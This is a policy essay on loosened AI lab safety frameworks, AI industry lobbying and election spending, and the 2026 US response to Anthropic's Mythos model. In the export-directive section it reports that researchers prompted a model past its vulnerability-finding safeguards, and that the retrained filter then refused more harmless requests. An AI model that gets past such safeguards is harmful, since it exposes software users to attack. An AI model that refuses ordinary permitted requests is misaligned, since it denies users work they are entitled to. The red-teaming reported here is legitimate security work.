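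Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, as thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some now considered safety commitments from any AI company worthless. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place. Their defence of Anthropic's candour is persuasive, but it concedes that few informed observers should have counted on the pause, which is the point that matters most to a forecaster.

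The table sets out the main revisions.

| Revision | Direction | Company's reason | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Looser | Short deadlines favoured frequent tests over thorough ones | Models can improve a great deal in six months |
| Anthropic, October 2024: ability to replicate and adapt autonomously leads to more tests, not automatically to stricter safeguards | Looser | This ability did not justify ASL-3 at the level first chosen | The company relaxed a limit as models approached it |
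| Anthropic, October 2024: new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tighter | Progress might outrun the company's ability to assess risks | The threshold proved hard to define |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025: adoption may depend on other developers | Looser | One company's safeguards cannot protect society | Every company can wait for the others |
| Anthropic, March 2025: no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels | A model may arrive before its tests |
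| OpenAI, April 2025: two thresholds instead of four levels | Clearer | Each threshold now leads to a specific action | Safeguards for Critical models remain unspecified |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion removed | Looser | It does not meet the criteria for a tracked category | AI could still spread disinformation and harm democracy |
| OpenAI, April 2025: requirements may change if a rival releases a risky system | Looser | The surrounding risk may have changed | It lets the least careful company set the standard |
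| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | Weapon-makers are likelier to use a jailbreak than stolen weights | The change came eight days before ASL-3 took effect |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: manipulation threshold and more internal reviews | Tighter | New evidence about these risks | The company still judges its own models |
| Anthropic, February 2026: general promise to pause removed | Looser | Pausing alone could leave less careful developers in front | It makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely |
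| Anthropic, February 2026: regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals | Tighter | The public should see the overall risk and the reasons for accepting it | The company sets and marks its own goals |
| Anthropic, April 2026: its oversight trust can request outside reviews | Tighter | More accountability | Outside review is otherwise mandatory only in narrow cases |
| Anthropic, July 2026: at least 200 employees see the unredacted risk report, instead of all regularly cleared staff | Looser | Some information is too sensitive for a growing company | Fewer people can notice a misleading redaction |

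Whether the revisions strengthened or weakened Anthropic's framework depends partly on what a reader values. The company now promises less but discloses more of what it knows. Its goals are not binding, but it has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026 the company's automated search for jailbreaks had matched or beaten the outside participants in its reward programme combined, almost three months ahead of schedule.

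### A threshold Anthropic says it has met

The new policy faced its first serious test in November 2026. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The policy gives an example of doubling. If computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain in a normal year, effective scale grows 9-fold. Two years' progress in one would then be

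$$9^2 = 81\text{-fold}$$

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the evaluation group METR, which saw the private version, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In the example above, that would be 9^1.97, or about 76-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

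On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The next day it told investors, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Outsiders cannot check that forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster.

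Under the current policy, meeting the threshold leads to more logging of internal work, ambitious security research, closer study of the models' behaviour and outside review of risk reports. It does not by itself require Anthropic to slow down. Three weeks later the company paused general releases of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but this was a separate, voluntary step. The old policy would have required much stronger security for a model this capable, or a pause unless the escape clause applied.

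Anthropic weakened its planned response nine months before the trigger. The response function set out earlier does not account for this, because it assumes that decay begins only after a response arrives. A forecaster who treated the policy as a prediction in 2024 would have been roughly right about the threshold but wrong about the reaction.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve companies' frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organizes responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had quantified how much risk they would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make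 them pause development.

SaferAI had also lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the October 2024 revision, because the company had replaced precise thresholds with more qualitative ones. This suggests a weakness in the rating method as well as in the policy. When a rating is based on a policy's text, companies score higher for making specific promises, including ones they later find they cannot keep.

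The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the summer 2025 edition, independent experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas, and the grades were averaged. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but SaferAI's ranking also puts Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Neither rating reflects Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

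### Why companies loosened their promises

In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The first reason is logically sound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four companies are competing, a company that delays loses 5, and each company's delay reduces risk by an amount worth 3 to each of the four. A company that delays alone gains 3 and loses 5, leaving it 2 worse off. If all four delay, each gains 12 and loses 5, leaving it 7 better off. A company in this position might sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to follow it alone.

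*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) likewise argues that measures to protect society as a whole spread their benefits widely but burden whoever takes them. It adds that in experimental games about climate change, players who did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay stopped cooperating, even when they wanted the cooperative outcome. Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival does are a form of coordination, but toward weaker safeguards. Anthropic's new promise to match careful competitors pushes toward stronger ones, provided Anthropic can see what those competitors are doing.

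But competition alone does not explain the timing. Anthropic already had competitors when it made its promise in 2023, and in 2026 it wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful companies continued, had not yet happened.

The dates better fit the explanation that developers revised their commitments because their models were nearing the thresholds. Anthropic relaxed its rule on insiders eight days before it first had to meet the ASL-3 standard. On 10 February 2026 it reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have obliged it to publish a detailed case that it had the resulting risks under control. Two weeks later it removed both the threshold and the obligation. It still published a similar report on the model, so it probably wasn't trying to avoid the paperwork. But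 a demanding commitment is easy to make when it won't apply for a long time, and the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold.

Poor early wording accounts for many of the smaller changes. In its framework's first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and found that some of its methods could not establish the safety margin it had promised. Its tests for biological weapons had a deeper problem. Models came to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could not use them to show that the risk was low or that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the results arrived. Some of the safeguards were also more than any company could achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND said that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible"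 and would probably need help from national security agencies. That is a good reason to rewrite a requirement for such security, but not to drop a promise to wait until it exists.

The lack of regulation is the hardest explanation to assess. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but wrote in February 2026 that federal policy had instead moved towards competitiveness and growth. That is accurate, but SB 53 had made published frameworks binding in January 2026, and this may also have discouraged ambitious promises. The law's effect is uncertain because Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties.

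The approaching thresholds therefore best explain when Anthropic loosened its policy, and competition best explains what it gave up. Both pressures would weaken other companies' promises just as those promises begin to matter. Williams and Freund also concluded from Anthropic's own reasoning that if only binding rules for everyone can solve the problem, the company should have been doing more to get them passed.

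## Lobbying and campaign money from the AI industry

AI lobbying grew fastest in 2023, when governments were adding rules, and by 2026 AI money was also funding campaigns for regulation. Critics of the federal government's withdrawal of rules still often blame AI companies' money, because those companies spent more on American politics each year during the withdrawal.

### How many organisations lobby, and what they spend

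Organisations that lobby the US federal government must disclose how much they spent and which subjects they raised. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in politics, searches these disclosures for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" (*AI Lobby Expands*). *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, counts individual lobbyists and includes lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles.

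| Year | Organisations lobbying on AI (OpenSecrets) | Lobbyists on AI issues (Public Citizen) | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 158 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 451 to 460, depending on the date of the count | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 648 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | Over 1,000 on Public Citizen's broader count | 3,570 | 26% |

The OpenSecrets figures come from Henshall's *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (2024), ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* and *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). The last row uses Public Citizen's method, which gave just over 300 organisations for 2022, about twice as many as OpenSecrets found, so it is not directly comparable with the OpenSecrets figures.

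The specialist AI developers at first spent little on lobbying, but their spending grew quickly. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million (digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, summarizing a *Financial Times* report). Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, similar to earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

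OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the government watchdog POGO. The three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

These totals are hard to reconcile with the *Financial Times* figures. They imply about $11 million for the first half of 2026, of which OpenAI and Anthropic would account for only $5.75 million. Nvidia would have spent over $5 million, but Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter. The two sources may count different payments, so it is safer to use each for its trend than to combine them.

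None of these sums is spending on AI policy alone. A company discloses one total for all its lobbying, which may also cover taxes, trade and privacy, and Henshall notes that outsiders don't know how much of it concerns AI. Counts of AI lobbyists also include anyone who raises AI even once in a year, alongside those who work on nothing else. By this measure, Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 AI lobbyists in 2025, more than Google. Some of the growth also comes from technology lobbyists relabelling themselves. In Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts*, Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology lobbying group, says that if you were already lobbying on technology, you have "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist".

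Word searches can also miss lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a company seeking electricity for data centres might write only "energy infrastructure". The European Union has no better data series, because companies on its transparency register declare only a range for their whole lobbying budget, with no separate figure for AI.

### The campaign groups

Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

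Leading the Future, the biggest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws, and it has separate arms to support Democrats and Republicans. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

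Public First, which has the same structure, wants stronger safeguards. Its non-profit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 and had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026), but a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

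Neither network is fully transparent. Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

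In 2025, Meta set up its own groups for state elections, one for California and one for other states, called the American Technology Excellence Project. Leading the Future also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida (WYSU, 2026). Totals for federal races leave out this state spending, although states have passed most of the binding AI rules in the United States.

The best total for AI industry spending on federal races is $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Two larger figures are not directly comparable. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups on both sides, including money the groups had not spent. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a total of $250 million, which includes about $170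 million from the cryptocurrency industry.

### The primaries and the November midterms

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Sledge found that more than two-fifths of that money concerned one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress in Manhattan. The table, based on Sataua and White, lists the best-documented contests.

| Race | AI money | Result |
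|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group: $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost in November |
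| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

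Each network lost three of its five races. Bores's defeat was Leading the Future's clearest success, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same AI law and also campaigned on AI safety. Kovacevich called the result an embarrassing loss for advocates of regulation. Brad Carson of Public First told the same reporter, in an article on Encode's website, that he would welcome another such fight because it had made AI safety more prominent.

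Leading the Future spent cautiously after June. Shortly before the election it had $34 million on hand but had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated that contested general-election races had received 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

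A group can claim a high success rate by backing safe candidates. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, advertised wins in 86 of 93 races but had won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

The losses are also weak evidence that AI money backfired. Democrats won large majorities in both houses, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and most of the losing candidates in the table were Republicans, whichever side of the AI debate supported them. Graham's opponent did use the issue, calling her "Data Center Darline". The local ballot measures are better evidence of public opinion because they carried no party labels. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of the 41 measures, although many were probably thinking of electricity bills rather than catastrophic risk.

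### Did the money drive the retreat?

Money could have weakened regulation by buying access to officials, getting the industry's wording into policy, or making politicians afraid of losing their seats.

The industry had access to Congress. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbyist–client relationships that Tanglis and O'Grady counted in 2025, while unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest. In an account carried by ABC News of how lobbyists "educate" Congress about AI, lawmakers and lobbyists called the campaign a success because no bill regulating AI had advanced. Henshall writes that companies that welcomed regulation in public took a different position in private meetings. But the absence of a law doesn't show that access prevented one, because Congress would also have passed nothing if its members had disagreed with one another.

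The Brennan Center (2025) found that much of the White House's AI Action Plan echoed points made by industry lobbyists, but officials who already shared the industry's views could have written the same plan. The evidence from California is firmer, because a legislative committee recorded that lawmakers had weakened SB 53 to satisfy opponents. This is probably the best-documented case of industry influence on AI policy, though the bill still passed.

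Electoral threats are the hardest to assess because when one succeeds, lawmakers never introduce the bill, and there is no record of the threat's effect. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's backers wanted to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. The attack on Bores could have warned others against proposing similar bills, but the message was mixed because a co-sponsor of the same law won the seat. The winner also rebuffed both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

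Leading the Future could not have influenced President Trump's revocation of Biden's order, the Senate vote on the moratorium or the White House's Action Plan, because it did not yet exist. It could have influenced only later decisions, such as the December 2025 order against state laws and the amendments that softened New York's RAISE Act. Ordinary lobbying began earlier, and Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) describes federal preemption as a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025. The moratorium failed despite lobbying by Microsoft and Meta.

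Regulation may also drive lobbying. The number of AI lobbyists was flat from 2020 to 2022, then rose by 66% in 2023 as governments proposed rules. The Hill reported that Public Citizen, when it published an earlier count, expected further growth in 2024 because federal agencies were carrying out Biden's order. A forecaster who saw lobbying and regulation rise together in 2023 might wrongly conclude that lobbying produces rules.

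AI companies also disagreed among themselves. Anthropic supported SB 53 and funded Public First, so its lobbying cannot simply be added to the opposition's. In Europe, the AI Now Institute, which is usually quick to blame the industry, attributed the move towards deregulation to gains by right-wing parties, the treatment of AI as a security matter and pressure from Trump.

Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but their data only measure lobbying activity, so they cannot establish this. There appears to be no research on AI that separates influence from activity. A convincing study would compare legislators the industry had targeted with others who had similar districts and voting records, and check whether their votes later diverged. The closest available comparison is between Bores and Lasher, but one pair of candidates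 is far too few to support a conclusion.

On present evidence, industry money probably weakened particular provisions and kept preemption on the agenda after Congress had rejected it. It is much less likely to have started the American retreat from AI regulation, which the Republican platform had promised in July 2024.

### Opposition that grows with the industry

If more capable AI makes companies richer, they can spend more on resisting rules just as the danger increases. The response function could include this by letting $k$, the strength with which society reacts, depend on money:

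$$k = k_0 \times \frac{F}{F + M}$$

Here $F$ is the money for regulation, $M$ is the money against it, and $k_0$ is how strongly society would react if nobody funded the opposition. With $80 million for Public First Action and about $100 million for Leading the Future, the fraction $F/(F+M)$ is 80/180, or 0.44. If only the opposition's money tripled, the fraction would fall to 80/380, or 0.21, and the response would be less than half as strong. If both sides' money tripled, the fraction would stay at 0.44.

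The record so far is closer to growth on both sides. An analyst writing as danieleth had expected the AI industry to become about as dominant in politics as cryptocurrency unless something changed, but revised this view as soon as Public First appeared (*Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*). Public First Action's organisers attributed their fundraising to a backlash against Leading the Future, which suggests that $F$ partly responds to $M$. But a quarter of the $80 million they raised came from Anthropic, itself an AI developer, so the balance could shift quickly if Anthropic's interests changed.

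The formula should carry little weight in a forecast. In Bores's race, the side favouring regulation supplied about 65% of the two networks' money and still lost. Public opinion also affects how much spending influences a race, and a politician may gain more votes by attacking an AI super PAC than they lose to its advertisements.

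## Claude Mythos and the reversal in Washington, April to July 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. This was the model that first alarmed officials, and unlike ChatGPT, it was not available to the public. The Trump administration had spent more than a year removing AI rules, but within 56 days of the announcement it issued an executive order on vetting frontier models, and within 66 days it forced two of Anthropic's newer models offline.

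### What Mythos could do

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an attacker steal data or take control of a machine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

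Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They were meant to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei guessed in May that other developers were one to three months behind and Chinese developers six to twelve.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. With only ten attempts, the true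 success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected system.

### From briefings to a draft order

Officials were worried before the announcement. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with technology executives a week before it, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cites CNBC. A Wall Street Journal report, *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, describes an April call that may have been the same one. A White House briefing had helped alarm Vance, who warned that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. His tone had changed sharply since the Paris summit fourteen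 months earlier.

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several of the largest American banks at the Treasury. The two officials wanted to make sure the banks were preparing for Mythos and models like it, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Three days later the Bank of Canada discussed the risk from such models with Canada's main lenders. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", although Anthropic had presented this as its own decision.

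The government was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the military unconditional use of its models. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, but on 17 April the White House described a meeting with Amodei as "productive and constructive" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access*, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by the end of the month officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the label and use Mythos. Officials also opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organizations access, citing security and computing capacity (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*).

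In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*). Hassett compared the oversight he expected for advanced models to the government's approval of new drugs, which upset several of the administration's allies.

### The cancelled signing

President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May in front of technology executives, some of whom were already flying to Washington. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before its scheduled start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, telephoned that morning to object. Sacks reportedly said that voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build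 competing models, also spoke with Trump, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

Both the industry and Trump's coalition were divided. Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order. A few days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the pro-Trump right had asked for mandatory testing.

This is more direct evidence of industry influence than any lobbying total, because reporters traced one decision to particular phone calls. But the callers were pushing Trump in a direction he already favoured. One of Axios' sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". The delay also lasted only twelve days.

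### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on day 56. Most of it concerns the government's own computer security. It also puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse where companies and officials can coordinate fixes for vulnerabilities, and it sets out a separate process for new models.

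1. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of hacking ability, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the partners who get early access.

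In the text, the 30 days come before release to partners, although some news reports described them as a period before public release. A public launch could therefore come even later. The leaked draft had allowed 90 days.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the process authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the NSA sets narrow criteria. Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework.

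### The export-control directive

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards against hacking, to a small group of partners. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable to identify vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent about the problem, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

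At 5:21 the next afternoon, day 66, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials regularly send chip exporters such letters about particular customers, but that a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department treated use of a model over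 the internet as an export. Companies had concluded from three of the department's advisory opinions that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department treat it as one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

The department let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the filter blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) says Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the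 right to reimpose the controls.

The directive came one day after Jassy's call. Officials adapted a power they already had, as Italy did against ChatGPT, while the executive order took eight weeks of argument and bound no developer. The directive is hard to classify because it formally restricted foreigners but in practice stopped an American company from serving Americans. Given that effect, it should be grouped with the rules on domestic developers.

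### Licensing in practice

On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full public launch. Sam Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Mayer Brown quotes a developer's announcement from the same day, evidently OpenAI's, in which the company called the restriction a "short-term step" and said it had told the government who the partners were.

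*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the outcome a "de facto" licensing system, in which a company needs permission to release a product and can lose that permission by breaking the conditions. By July frontier developers were in much the same position. OpenAI had held back a launch because officials asked, and Anthropic had accepted conditions under threat of renewed controls. For 18 days Anthropic had needed an actual licence to serve foreign users. After seeing a competitor suddenly lose its best product, a company may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

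No statute requires a developer to submit a model, and the order explicitly creates no such duty, but this also leaves companies without the protections that usually come with a licence, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Conner wrote on 13 October that the administration had still not published its framework, which left it unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that Senate Democrats had already called the government's approach "unpredictable" when AI companies visited the White House on 4 August.

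Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process the government would eventually improvise under pressure. It did so seventeen days later because the framework did not yet exist, even though Trump had signed the order by then. Anthropic did not object in principle to a power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted Congress to create one with clear and fair rules.

### Public experience and private briefing

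In April 2026, officials were reacting to briefings about a model that only about 50 organizations could use, whereas in 2023 they had reacted to products that they and millions of voters had tried.

| | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Mythos and Fable |
|---|---|---|
| How officials learned of the danger | Public use, press coverage and open warnings | Briefings, company reports and, in June, a call from Amazon |
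| Danger they discussed | Many kinds, from false information to extinction | Mainly cyberattacks on banks, hospitals and other infrastructure |
| Time to an American executive order | 334 days from ChatGPT, 230 from GPT-4 | 56 days from the announcement |
| Strongest federal measure | Duty to report large training runs and safety tests | Directive that took two models offline |

The second response was four to six times as fast, partly because the government already had a testing body and agreements with developers, and policy writers had already proposed a short review period before release. Trump's order was also much narrower than Biden's.

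The danger was also easier to act on. Bessent could tell a bank to repair its software, which was more specific than any advice anyone could have given a company about extinction in 2023.

Private briefings make the trigger hard to date. If CNBC's timing is right, the first known reaction came seven days before the public announcement. The trigger was whatever officials had learned by then, and outsiders may never know when they learned it.

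The episode is also evidence against treating $P(t)$, the receptivity of those in power, as a single number for each government. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to block state rules on AI development, and within weeks the same officials were considering whether to require approval for new models. The more likely explanation is that this administration was always more receptive to threats to national security than to other AI risks, since its 2025 Action Plan had warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks while calling for fewer rules. A less likely explanation is that Mythos seemed dangerous enough to overcome low receptivity.

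### Capability, continuity or a quarrel

The simplest explanation is that measured capability finally drove policy. Earlier warnings about hacking had little effect. Anthropic had sent someone to testify to Congress on the subject about six months before, and OpenAI's decision in February to treat a model as highly capable in cybersecurity led to no known federal rule. But Mythos came with evidence of specific flaws in software that governments and banks were using. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence at the bank meeting as a sign that the worry was about the financial system and unrelated to the administration's clashes with Anthropic.

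This explains April and May well, but not the June directive. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already released, did almost as well as Mythos in British tests of a complete cyberattack, and the US government left it on the market. Anthropic also found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable had identified in Amazon's report. In the one case where Fable had written an exploit, all eight models Anthropic tried could write one too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check it. Officials may have feared that a small bypass would lead to a larger one, but they never published their reasons.

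CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argues that Mythos barely changed the administration's approach. Participation was voluntary, and most major developers had already agreed to let the government test their models before release. On this view, the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies. That is a fair reading of the order's text, but it fits poorly with the following weeks, when one leading developer lost its newest models and another delayed a launch. A forecaster who coded only the order would record a weak measure on the third rung of the response ladder and miss the strongest federal action of the period.

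The evidence that the directive grew out of a quarrel comes largely from what officials told Axios. One said of Anthropic, "They screwed us", and another source complained that the company had at first refused to treat Amazon's findings as a real issue. About two weeks earlier, the administration had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had revoked that access without needing a threat and had never refused to fix the problem Amazon found. Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

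Policy towards Anthropic was erratic. The Pentagon told contractors to purge the company's products, then said within a month that they could disregard the instruction for now (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But a White House official denied any link between the Pentagon dispute and the directive, and the complaint that prompted the directive came from one of Anthropic's own partners. The White House had also spent April trying to repair its relationship with the company.

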